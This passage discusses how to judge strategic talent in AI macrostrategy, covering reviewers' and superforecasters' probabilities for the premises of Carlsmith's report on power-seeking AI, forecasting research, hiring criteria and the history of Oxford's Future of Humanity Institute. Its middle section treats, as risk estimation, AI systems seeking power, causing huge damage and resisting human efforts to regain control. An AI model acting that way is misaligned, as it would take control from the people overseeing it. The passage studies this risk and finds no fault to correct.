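The discussion of Nanda's argument produced several alternatives to a research record, and an objection to each.

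| Evidence of good judgement | Objection |
|---|---|
| A record of accurate, non-obvious predictions | Many strategic questions take too long to resolve |
| A coherent model of the world that makes plausible predictions | It is hard to assess and produces many false positives |
| Noticing an important issue years before others | This is a special case of a forecasting record, and the usual scores do not capture it |
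| Influence on policy | Political success is a different skill, and many influential politicians have been incompetent at other things |

Forecasting records are the easiest of these to check, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warns that accuracy feedback on existential risk is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The persuasion tournament later supported this, since participants' accuracy on early questions did not correlate significantly with their opinions about extinction.

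A coherent model is worth having, but coherence depends partly on writing skill. Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a coherent model in their 2008 debate, and the two models could not both be right.

Noticing an issue early is more impressive, and Nanda gives particular credit to people whose positions once seemed ridiculous but later proved correct. However, if 100 people each warn about a different neglected problem and five of the problems become serious, five people will look far-sighted even if all 100 were guessing. Because of this selection effect, we would need to know what else a person had warned about to judge their foresight, and people tend to forget warnings that came to nothing.

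The commenter who proposed influence meant influence over decisions, such as export controls on chips, more than winning office. An adviser who changes a policy must understand how governments work but may still have chosen the wrong policy, so influence is better evidence of knowing how to get something done than of knowing what to do. Another participant noted that many people with demonstrated strategic skill have agendas, so their public statements may not match what they believe.

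None of these measures is good enough to identify a person whose conclusions everyone else should adopt. Nanda points out that the apparently competent people disagree a great deal, so they cannot all be very accurate. One commenter added that discovering that every expert is less reliable than you thought should make you less certain of whatever you learned from them, but is not a reason to listen to different experts.

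If an author's reputation is such weak evidence that the work is right, someone has to check the work itself. A reader of Karnofsky's posts suggested that effective altruists should do minimal-trust investigations of one another's analyses, and should use that name for them. Criticising a respected colleague can look like an accusation of dishonesty, and the label would show that checking is a normal part of research.

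### How reviewers rated Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith's report received more of this scrutiny than most. Open Philanthropy invited people to review it and give a probability for each of its six premises, and twelve let their answers be published. Their overall estimates of existential catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The median was just under 3%, reasonably close to Carlsmith's 5%, but half of the estimates were below 1% or above 50%.

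In a separate exercise, Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasting company Good Judgment, under a $231,000 contract, to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one superforecasters first answered alone, then could question one another on a shared platform before making their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

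| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ten invited reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 10–90% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 20–90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 40% | 58% | 0.1–80% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10–95% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.5–95% |
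| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50–98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.00002–65% |

The last column leaves out Soares, who combined several premises, and an anonymous academic whose answers were partly unclear. One of the ten gave no figure for the sixth premise.

People can agree on the overall risk while disagreeing about the premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that people could build such AI by 2070, but a 95% chance that it would cause enormous damage if the first three premises held. The engineer put these chances at 90% and 10%. The two would want quite different evidence, but a survey of overall estimates alone would not show this.

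The superforecasters' total was a fifth of Carlsmith's, even though they rated each of the first three premises as more likely. Multiplied together, those premises come to 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith, while the last three come to 0.5% and 25%. The superforecasters therefore thought a dangerous situation involving powerful AI was more likely, but they were far more confident that people would get out of it, or that losing power would not count as a catastrophe.

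Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as substantially a question of ethics, and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. If the superforecasters had given that premise Carlsmith's 95%, the product of their probabilities would have more than doubled, even if their forecasts of events had stayed the same.

When probabilities are multiplied together, a few extreme answers can determine the total. Thorstad gave 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% raises Thorstad's total from 0.00002% to about 0.7%. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one reader laughed at the original total and told the reviewers to practise calibration. Another replied that very low probabilities are not wrong in principle, since anyone who considers millions of possibilities must give most of them a tiny probability, but agreed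 that some of the reviewers' numbers were ridiculous.

The totals did not always match the premises either. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he worried that long chains of premises produce answers that are too low. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six premises together. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products, but a reader could quote either figure. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. The later date and the different wording may each explain part of the increase from 1%.

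Several reviewers also disputed how the argument was divided into premises. Lifland wanted to ask what it would take to reach a safe situation, instead of how people might avoid each step towards disaster, and thought the focus on catastrophe led to underestimates. Nanda wanted a separate premise for "warning shots", smaller disasters that prompt people to act in time. One anonymous reviewer asked for a simpler argument, and another thought it neglected the connection between misaligned AI and human misuse.

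### Did the breakdown bring people closer?

The reviews show where people differed much more clearly than they show whether anyone changed their mind. The invited reviewers answered only once, after reading the report, so some may have moved towards Carlsmith's view without it being recorded, but they still disagreed widely. Muehlhauser complained that short papers cannot persuade, yet about two person-hours of reading did not bring this group to agreement either. The report was more useful as a basis for later work. At least one other group of forecasters discussed it section by section before making their own estimates.

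Carlsmith changed his estimate only slightly after seeing the superforecasters' answers. He found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and good short-term forecasters have not shown that they can predict events decades away. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried. But he recognised that higher estimates from the superforecasters would have been a reason for more confidence, so lower ones had to be a reason for at least slightly less.

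One reason for the lack of movement may be that both sides already knew the same arguments. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight each consideration deserves, which is harder to debate than whether somebody has overlooked one. Successful forecasters may be particularly good at this weighing, in which case their forecasts could be better than the reasons they write down. Dividing an argument into premises does not help much, because people have to weigh the considerations again for each premise. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration deliberately looked for cruxes, but even there, one of the best short-term questions would have closed little of the gap between the two sides.

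The breakdown does help researchers choose what to study next. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on how likely a trillion-dollar disaster was to grow until humanity permanently lost power. To investigate that disagreement, researchers could study how quickly governments and companies have regained control after earlier technological failures, and which of their methods would still work against an AI system trying to stop them. More research on when AI will arrive could not settle the disagreement.

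## What talent does this work need?

Spotting the one disagreement that deserves a year of study takes judgement that Flynn believed very few people have. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* describes disentanglement as an aptitude, like one for languages or mathematics, that does not necessarily come with other talents or expertise. Flynn had tried it and failed, and had watched much cleverer people struggle with it. Flynn thought that good work was easy to recognise once finished, even for people who could not have done it themselves, but that it was very hard to predict who would produce it, and that past success was the only good indicator.

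Flynn had been the Future of Humanity Institute's main recruiter for over a year, so this opinion deserves some weight. But it combines four claims that could be true or false separately: the aptitude is distinct from other talents, it is rare, people can recognise its results, and nobody can predict who has it.

A recruiter is badly placed to judge whether skill at disentanglement is distinct from general ability. Nearly everyone who applies to a research institute at Oxford is clever, so small differences in cleverness will predict little among them, even if cleverness matters a great deal in general. Suppose general ability and skill at disentanglement have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population. Among the top tenth in ability, the correlation would be only about 0.23. The recruiter would meet many brilliant people who were bad at disentanglement and could easily conclude that ability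 and this skill are barely related.

It is also hard to know how rare this talent is, because few people have tried the work. Karnofsky (2022) listed strategic questions in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* and urged suitable readers to work on them. A commenter who was considering grants for such attempts had met many people who were glad others might try, but few who had made a substantial effort themselves.

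If good disentanglement is easy to recognise, competent judges who don't know the author should agree about it. Flynn's example was Bostrom, who was already famous, and quality is easier to see in work that everyone admires. Muehlhauser, an experienced judge, needed about eight of Khan's papers on computer chips to see that they amounted to strategic progress. Judges may also prefer people who think as they do. *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* describes a common style of thinking at that organisation, which includes modelling many things with something like utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) rather than in terms of rights, virtues or complex systems. In its author's experience, conversations with people elsewhere go in different directions.

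### What employers and advisers look for

Muehlhauser's *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* ends with a list of traits candidates should have. They should be able to divide a vague question into its most important parts, define concepts that help with prediction, and turn "a fuzzy mess of lots of factors" into structured arguments, usually with only weak evidence. They should also work fast, avoid tangents, and reason about evidence as superforecasters do.

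Karnofsky (2021), in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, considers research on such topics one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at, mainly because it requires so much self-direction. He expects many people to find it hard just to keep working and producing anything. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, asks for research taste, strong writing, and enjoyment of speculative work whose conclusions nobody can check against reality in its 2026 profile *Macrostrategy research*. It also asks for the ability to persist with little guidance, since there may be nobody more experienced to ask.

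All three want people who can tell which questions matter, work without much feedback, and explain their reasoning clearly. They differ more on background:

| | Muehlhauser | Karnofsky | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative skill | At least moderate, enough to pick up the basics of growth theory quickly | Exceptional mathematical ability is not required | Helpful, but not always essential |
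| Knowledge of the subject | Learn fast and talk to specialists | A talented generalist can catch up on AI alignment within a year | A strong understanding of AI, and perhaps depth in another discipline |
| Credentials | Not on the list | Trying the work is a better guide | A doctorate only for academic jobs, though academic success can help show fit |

The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may not be independent. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky worked together at Open Philanthropy, and somebody from 80,000 Hours replied to Karnofsky's 2022 post that the organisation would link to it. The lists also describe traits that experienced people think they have seen in successful researchers, but none includes how many unsuccessful researchers had the same traits.

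The policy specialist who commented on Nanda's post about strategic judgement gave a different list, starting with an understanding of politics and power. To illustrate this skill, the commenter suggested reading the leaked group chat in which American officials discussed strikes on Yemen, then immediately writing two pages on the power relations between the participants. The list also includes knowledge of several fields or professional worlds, the ability to explain an idea in another group's terms, and a willingness to be thought wrong by everyone. The commenter argued that members of a close intellectual community all read the same things, so new insights have to come from outside it. Politics is probably so prominent in the list because the commenter identified good strategists largely by their influence on policy. The list also partly allows for the objection that institutions are best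 understood from the inside. When a reader raised a similar point with Karnofsky, he agreed that some exposure to governments or companies is important, but thought people could get it by talking to insiders, without necessarily spending several years inside.

Karnofsky also says that the best candidates could invent a worldview and have it named after them, but would choose to work on questions that a community already considers important. He was struck by the example of Nate Soares, who abandoned a ten-year project to redesign government so that he could support an AI safety organisation, which he then joined. Muehlhauser similarly warns against too much attachment to academic freedom. This preference makes sense for a grant-maker that needs an answer, but it excludes people who are original partly because they ignore what others consider important. Such people might notice that the community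 has chosen the wrong questions.

### What predicted accurate forecasts

Forecasting is the skill closest to disentanglement that researchers have measured thoroughly. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 participants in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Over two years, they made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 possible events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device. The participants took psychological tests beforehand, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to teams or to training in probability.

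| What the researchers measured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Score on a test of visual patterns | 0.23 |
| Scores on two tests of political knowledge | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking (weighing evidence against one's own view) | 0.10 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

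A correlation of 0.23 is useful for choosing among thousands of people but not for judging an individual. Someone in the upper half on the pattern test would have about a 57% chance of being in the upper half for accuracy, instead of the 50% expected by chance. Intelligence may matter more than this, because these participants differed little in ability. On a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, they averaged 2.10 out of 3, close to the 2.18 average for MIT students.

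Intelligence also mattered less as people practised. Its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.22 over the first 50 questions to 0.10 over the last 50. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of tournaments. Forecasting therefore seems to be partly a skill that people can improve with ordinary effort.

The largest correlation in the table, for frequent updating, is the easiest to misread, because people who revise a forecast often can use later news, when the outcome is easier to see. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the advantage of frequent updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. Updating is a good habit, but it is weak evidence that someone will form a sensible opinion before there is any news, as a strategist usually has to.

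Forecasters' past accuracy predicted their later accuracy well. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the gap between the two groups persisted for the rest of the tournament. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also treats forecasting skill as a stable trait and finds that intelligence consistently predicts it.

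For forecasting, however, a track record is no longer the only good sign of talent. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). The test measures abilities such as using base rates (how often similar events happen) and includes real forecasting questions. Two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who interviewed only the top quarter would still miss a third of them. An article of the same name in the newsletter Telling the Future points out that the test identifies the worst forecasters better than the best. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that some quick tests are better for identifying weak forecasters and others for finding the top tier.

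### Answering questions and finding them

In the tournament, the intelligence agency wrote the questions. They stayed open for 109 days on average, and participants saw their scores each time a question closed. People doing disentanglement have neither a ready-made question nor a score. Karnofsky remembers having to pose a question and answer it at the same time in GiveWell's early days, without recognised standards or helpful mentors and reviewers. A commenter on Flynn's post noted that Tetlock's book on superforecasters distinguishes generating questions from answering them and focuses on answering.

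Psychologists study the other half under the name "problem finding". *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants and found that people who are good at problem finding also tend to score higher on creativity, though the correlation is modest (about 0.2). Measuring intelligence is not a good substitute for measuring problem finding directly. Kim's 2005 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas, so the two share only about 3% of their variation. Critics consider some of the studies in that analysis too old.

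The most suggestive study measured how art students set themselves a problem and compared this with their later careers. In the 1960s Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 students a table of objects and asked them to choose some, arrange them and draw the result. Those who handled more objects and chose more unusual ones made drawings that experts rated as more original, and they tended to be more successful as artists seven years later. The sample was small, and drawing a still life is very different from working on nuclear strategy.

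Research on scientists' careers partly supports Flynn's trust in past success. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. But some scientists tend to write highly cited papers throughout their careers. A single success or failure is therefore a poor guide, and judging a scientist well takes a long series of papers. A strategist who spends two years on each report may have written too few by the time an employer has to make a hiring decision. Citations also measure influence, not whether a strategic conclusion was right.

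The forecasting research is directly relevant to one part of Muehlhauser's list, the careful weighing of evidence, but it helps much less in finding someone who can divide up a confused question. An employer could hire a different person for each skill, since an excellent forecaster may have no idea what to ask and someone good at asking questions may be badly overconfident about the answers. The two would need to work closely together, because a tentative answer often changes the question.

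### Could conditions matter more than people?

One of Flynn's commenters suspected that the community made it hard to be creative, and that this was a bigger problem than a shortage of talent. The commenter used the comedian John Cleese's distinction between an "open" state of mind, good for having ideas, and a "closed" one, good for finishing defined tasks. AI strategy seemed to the commenter especially likely to keep people in the closed state, because effective altruists often see their work as an obligation, the problem is enormous and urgent, and brilliant people have already failed at it. The prestige of leading figures such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky also makes newcomers afraid to say something foolish. The commenter had more ideas when there was no penalty for bad ones, and recommended rewarding people for the number of ideas they produce.

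The commenter admitted to not having seriously studied the research on creativity, but some of it supports their view. Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer collected daily diaries from 177 employees at American companies and reported in 2002 that people were less likely to think creatively on days of high time pressure. The exception was people who could concentrate on one task and felt they were "on a mission". AI strategists may well feel this way, so urgency need not harm their creativity if their employers protect them from interruptions and other duties.

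Experiments mostly find that people produce more ideas by working separately and pooling the results than by brainstorming in a group, although another commenter found group brainstorming more productive than thinking alone. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed that groups produce fewer ideas largely because only one member can speak at a time. Letting people develop ideas alone before discussing them is sensible, and it also keeps the most prestigious person's opinion from reaching everyone first.

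The Good Judgment Project allows a direct comparison of people and conditions, though for forecasting rather than disentanglement. Mellers and colleagues found that personal traits had a joint correlation with accuracy of 0.31, and conditions (teams and training) had one of 0.34, so they explained about 10% and 12% of the variation. The correlation was 0.54 for what people did during the tournament and 0.64 for all the measures together.

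Because the researchers assigned conditions at random, the benefit of teams is almost certainly real. Each team had about fifteen members, who shared articles, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's reasoning, after some instruction in how to do this well. But the figures of 10% and 12% do not show that conditions and people are about equally important in general, because the participants were all fairly able. Personal traits would have looked more important in a group with a wider range of ability. The tournament supports the commenter's general point, but it did not test the particular complaints because it did not vary urgency, prestige or fear of embarrassment.

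Even so, it would be odd for an organisation to spend months searching for someone with a rare aptitude and then have them work alone. Employers can provide good colleagues, who in this tournament had a slightly larger effect than the measured difference in intelligence.

### Cheap tests of fit

If people were unsure of their ability, Flynn advised them to find a "sticky" question, try to make progress on it and send in anything that went well. A commenter objected that the post told readers they were probably unsuited to the work and then set them an undefined task, which practically guaranteed that few would attempt it. The commenter suggested that Bostrom or another proven researcher could instead set an under-defined question for a one- or two-page essay and give each entrant a "disentanglement grade". The commenter expected most entries to fail within a paragraph, which would make marking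 quick.

Even an imperfect essay test could be worthwhile. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 entrants have the talent, and that the test passes 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. It would pass 16 talented people and 98 others, so about 14% of those who passed would have the talent, up from 2% of all entrants. That is too few to hire on the result alone, but it is a much better group to invite for a longer trial. The test would also reject four talented people, who might take the grade too seriously. Nobody can know whether these figures are realistic until someone compares the grades with entrants' later work.

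80,000 Hours suggests choosing one research question and spending 10 or 20 hours on it. It does not expect important discoveries, but thinks people will learn what this kind of thinking feels like and may get a blog post out of it. Karnofsky describes a longer test, with a point at each stage where it is reasonable to stop:

1. Read a question and imagine working on it for a whole day. Stop if you can't picture what you would do.
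2. Learn enough background to start writing, without trying to read everything. Stop if the reading keeps growing and you never feel ready.
3. Set aside a day. Stop if several attempts fail to produce two hours of focused work that leaves you further along.
4. Find four weeks and aim for about 60 hours of focused work. Stop if it doesn't feel like work you can do.
5. Spend several months on a draft that argues for at least one useful point, and ask other people what they think of it.

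Karnofsky expects most people to stop during the first three stages, which do not require leaving a job. These stages mainly test whether someone can work without instructions. He considers this the hardest part, and no intelligence test would reveal it. However, each early stage relies on the person's own sense of progress, which can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A confident writer may produce pages of nonsense and believe the work is going well. Karnofsky recalls spending long stretches of 2007 playing a video game because he could not work out what he wanted to say, and he might have failed the third stage on many of those days.

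A trial of 20 hours can show whether someone enjoys the work, can narrow a large question and can write a clear page about it, but not whether their conclusions are right or whether they would have an important idea in the second year. Karnofsky thinks a good deal of useful thinking happens in the background, so one day a week for a year achieves more than a fifth of what a full-time year would. If so, spreading the 20 hours over a month or two is better than using them in a single weekend.

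Karnofsky guesses that an excellent candidate needs a year of full-time work, or two to three years at one day a week, to get a more reliable answer about whether they suit this work. By then they should have made several new and valid points, and at least a few people whose judgement they respect should agree that they have. Their first pieces need not be original. He suggests explaining a well-known argument in detail, or criticising one of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates, because writing down even a conventional view tends to expose points that its author had not understood.

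## Why has this work been hard to scale or teach?

Anyone can try Karnofsky's tests on their own, but an organisation that wants a steady supply of strategists has to find, pay and supervise them. The best-documented attempt to do this took place at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Flynn was recruiting when the 2017 post appeared.

### Flynn's forecast

Flynn thought that the shortage of disentanglement was holding up policy work as well as research. Flynn expected a strategic direction and concrete policy recommendations to follow once researchers had answered the questions that disentanglement produced. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* predicted that this would "open up the floodgates" for putting policy into practice and create work for dozens or hundreds of people. It advised most people interested in AI policy to spend the meantime studying, building careers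 in government or industry, and preparing to mobilise at short notice.

Flynn argued for waiting because early choices are hard to undo. Legislators rarely pass the exact opposite of a law that people have just lobbied for, and starting an arms race is much easier than stopping one. Flynn listed several questions that nobody could yet answer with confidence, including whether intellectual property law should be tighter or looser for machine learning, and whether developers should be liable for accidents even without proof of carelessness (strict liability).

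Governments answered some of these questions anyway. Japan loosened its copyright law for machine learning in 2018, and the European Union did so in 2019, though it let most rights holders opt out. In 2024 the EU extended strict liability for defective products to software and adopted the AI Act, a broad law on the uses of AI. Officials made these decisions for ordinary reasons, such as helping local industry and protecting consumers, and did not need a theory of the transition to advanced AI.

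AI governance grew fastest after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the subject urgent for politicians. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys rules and proposals outside the leading powers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had reviewers from 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in 2017 as a programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. But strategists still disagree about most of the entangled questions on Flynn's list, including how open AI research should be and how to calm an arms race.

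Flynn was therefore right that AI policy would soon need many more people, but wrong about what would create the demand. A commenter who claimed inside knowledge of Washington policymaking came closer, writing that AI would not stay neglected for long and that governments would adopt less carefully considered policies if strategists said nothing. The commenter added that people who made recommendations early would gain contacts and a reputation, and would have more influence later. Another commenter doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear, and suggested trying policies and learning from the results.

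### Acting without the answers

People can often act sensibly without knowing how things will turn out. Vinding compares this to chess in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*. Players cannot foresee how a game will go, but they know that losing pieces for nothing is usually bad. Engineers can likewise plan a large project without knowing which problems will come up. Vinding, who wants to reduce suffering, thinks that building up a movement, increasing concern about suffering and promoting cooperation would help in most possible futures.

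The comparison with chess has a weakness, because players learned their rules of thumb from a huge number of finished games, and nobody has seen a finished transition to advanced AI. Some rules that help an individual player can also do harm when everyone follows them. For example, gaining resources and strengthening one's position is good advice for each company in a race, but the race may become more dangerous if they all follow it. Vinding accepts that broader aims bring more uncertainty, and claims only that some fairly robust strategies remain.

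Flynn agreed with that much and counted three or four robust recommendations to governments, such as funding safety research. The disagreement is about how many more there are. Policies that collect evidence are good candidates. In November 2023 the British government set up an institute to test advanced AI models, and such testing is useful whether takeoff is slow or fast and whichever company is ahead. The 2026 survey of middle powers cites that institute's report on a security incident and Anthropic's investigation of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity tests, evidence that nobody could have obtained in 2017 by reasoning alone.

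Other policies do look premature. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for models that people can use for almost anything. Legislators had to add those rules later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

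In October 2023 an American executive order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers soon made large gains by letting models compute for longer when answering, which a training threshold does not measure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

These examples only partly support Flynn's advice to wait. The executive order lasted less than 15 months, so at least some early choices are easy to undo, though statutes last longer. People who had thought about general AI could notice the gap in the draft AI Act, and some pointed it out in 2021. They could influence the text because they took part while officials were still writing it.

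The argument for waiting is stronger when adopting a policy means assuming one answer to an entangled question. In October 2022, for example, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. People who mainly fear that China will take the lead can regard this as a success, while those more worried about a race can reply that it made cooperation harder. The policy's effects on chip supply don't show which danger matters more.

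### The Research Scholars Programme

The institute had many applicants but often found them unsuitable. Sandberg recalls that they were too focused on narrow topics and had too little interest in connecting their research with other people's. In 2018 the institute started the Research Scholars Programme, under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, to train the kind of researcher it wanted. Scholars received a salary for two years and largely chose their own work.

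The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page describes the programme's aim as helping people choose actions for their overall effect on the long-term future. Scholars did not have to work on macrostrategy, and could spend much of their time advising governments, running workshops or writing software. Applicants listed questions they wanted to answer, then described two possible projects and their biggest worries about each. Those who did well completed a trial task and an interview. Successful applicants did not have to carry out their proposed projects.

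By 2020 the programme offered scholars a fairly loose structure:

- up to four six-week projects a year, each with a supervisor;
- a larger project lasting three to six months in the second year;
- a meeting with a personal adviser every two weeks;
- a review every three months, with an advisory board that the scholar chose;
- regular seminars on unfinished work.

The Future of Humanity Institute expected scholars to gain more from the people around them than from these arrangements. It also ran a shorter summer fellowship, after a similar one at the Centre for Effective Altruism. *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like* and its comments give the numbers:

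| Programme | Length | Applications | People who started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scholars, first intake | Two years | About 150 | 9 |
| Research scholars, second intake | Two years | About 250 | 10 |
| Summer fellowship, 2019 | A summer | About 90 | 11 |
| Summer fellowship, 2020 | Six weeks | About 300 | 27 |

The two-year programme therefore took about 5% of applicants. Cotton-Barratt recalled that just under half of the scholars were unknown to the selection committee before they applied, so the programme reached people outside the institute's circle.

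About 11 of the first 19 scholars described their experience for prospective applicants. Most valued the freedom and the conversations, but several found the lack of structure difficult. One had expected to manage well, having written a master's thesis in mathematics with hardly any supervision. For the thesis, the scholar had years of experience in mathematics, a supervisor had suggested the theorem, and a proof was either valid or not. At the institute, the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often could not tell whether a paper was good or whether to change approach.

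Others missed working towards a common goal in a close team, or wanted more senior colleagues in their own subject. One had attended fewer conferences and given fewer talks than in a previous job. Another had gained more in personal growth and "soft skills" than in career or altruistic impact. The programme's manager warned that these answers probably weren't representative and that people who had left may have had different opinions.

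Ten scholars left the Future of Humanity Institute's research scholars programme in autumn 2020, and the institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight. Three stayed at the institute, one to help lead its biotechnology team, one to research AI safety and one to manage the programme. One became an analyst at CSET, one took a fellowship in AI ethics, and two planned further degrees. The eighth received $200,000 to run a new organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Carina Prunkl, who took the fellowship, is now a lead author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

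These are good results for a programme meant to help people choose their work. But most of the scholars went into specialised fields or further study, so the programme added few people to disentangle questions full-time. How much the programme helped is also unclear, because there were twenty applicants for each place and those selected might have done well anyway.

Cotton-Barratt (2020) took this problem seriously in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session. The programme's managers were surveying scholars, following their careers and comparing them with people who had narrowly missed a place, but had no plans to publish the results because it would be hard to keep such a small group anonymous. Cotton-Barratt also explained that the programme could fail without anyone noticing if scholars did fairly good work but would have done even better elsewhere, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure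 is surprisingly motivating or because the institute's community had become too inward-looking.

Even a large benefit from the programme would have been hard to detect. Suppose 30% of such people would do valuable strategic work without the programme and 50% would with it. Comparing 19 scholars with 19 people who narrowly missed out would have only about a one in four chance of giving a statistically significant result. An 80% chance would require about 90 people in each group, which would take nine or ten years of intakes. Somebody would also have to judge which work was valuable.

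### How the institute grew and closed

The institute's culture suited people who liked directing their own work. Sandberg describes a tolerance for eccentrics, very few planning meetings and little concern for credentials. Bostrom tried to protect researchers from teaching and paperwork. People talked so constantly that Sandberg often failed to reach his desk in the morning.

The university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so the institute hired people for two or three years at a time and kept those who fitted in. Sandberg estimates that it offered about 30% of them an extension. At that rate, finding ten lasting researchers would mean hiring about 33. The figure seems to support Flynn's belief that nobody can identify the right people in advance, but it is rough and covers everyone the institute hired. Some people may also have missed out on an extension for reasons unrelated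 to their work, such as a shortage of funds in the early years.

In later years, hiring limited the work more than money did. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute £13.3 million in 2018, but much of it remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped them. Open Philanthropy recommended another £1.3 million in May 2020 to hire future scholars (*Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*), but a hiring freeze began later that year.

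The Future of Humanity Institute's *Summer Research Fellowship* did not open for applications in 2021. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. Its staff had trouble using money even when a funder and the university had both approved it. They had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account.

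Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world." The institute particularly wanted to hire senior people from other disciplines and people without a conventional academic background, but university rules made this nearly impossible.

The Future of Humanity Institute was partly to blame for its own closure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former employee, wrote that being uncooperative constantly caused it serious problems. In his August 2021 resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research before relations with the university. Sandberg admits that the institute invested too little in university politics and did not develop a proper internal structure as it grew. The Global Priorities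 Institute, a more conventional academic group in the same faculty, has since shut down too, but it outlasted the Future of Humanity Institute. This suggests that the rules alone did not cause the earlier closure.

In January 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated an offensive email about race that he had written in 1996. In August it concluded that he did not hold racist views, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. According to Bostrom, the university said it closed the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and denied any connection with the email.

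One member told Sandberg that an administrator who copied the institute's structure would be creating a "cargo cult", a reference to Pacific islanders who were said to have built imitation airstrips in the hope that supply planes would return. The member thought that what mattered was having the right people, who are rare, and a particular intellectual culture. This may be true, but it is hard to test because anyone can blame a failed copy on having the wrong people. The member also thought that the culture had already spread to other groups, so the closure did not destroy all of it.

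### Today's routes into the work

80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research related to AI, though this is a guess and depends on whom one counts. It lists eleven organisations as places to do such work, but several mainly make grants or do technical research. It considers Forethought the clearest example of an organisation devoted to the subject.

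The most direct training route 80,000 Hours names is Forethought's stream in MATS, a fellowship programme that matches newcomers with experienced researchers. MATS had about 100 fellows in the summer of 2025, but most worked on technical AI safety, and each stream is only a small part of the programme. Fellowships at Constellation, the Future Impact Group and the Foresight Institute may also allow work on strategic questions. 80,000 Hours suggests that some people first try AI governance or technical safety, where the questions are more concrete and the answers are easier to check.

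Nobody seems to offer many people two years of freedom in one place any more. The newer fellowships are usually shorter and tied to a mentor's interests. This avoids some of the confusion the Oxford scholars described, but gives fellows less practice at finding their own questions.

### Why the field has stayed small

University rules explain much of what happened in Oxford, but not the size of the whole field. The Centre for the Governance of AI did well after becoming independent of the university. Forethought and the AI Futures Project are also independent, yet macrostrategy remains tiny. The governance centre may have grown more easily because governments and companies were asking for its kind of research.

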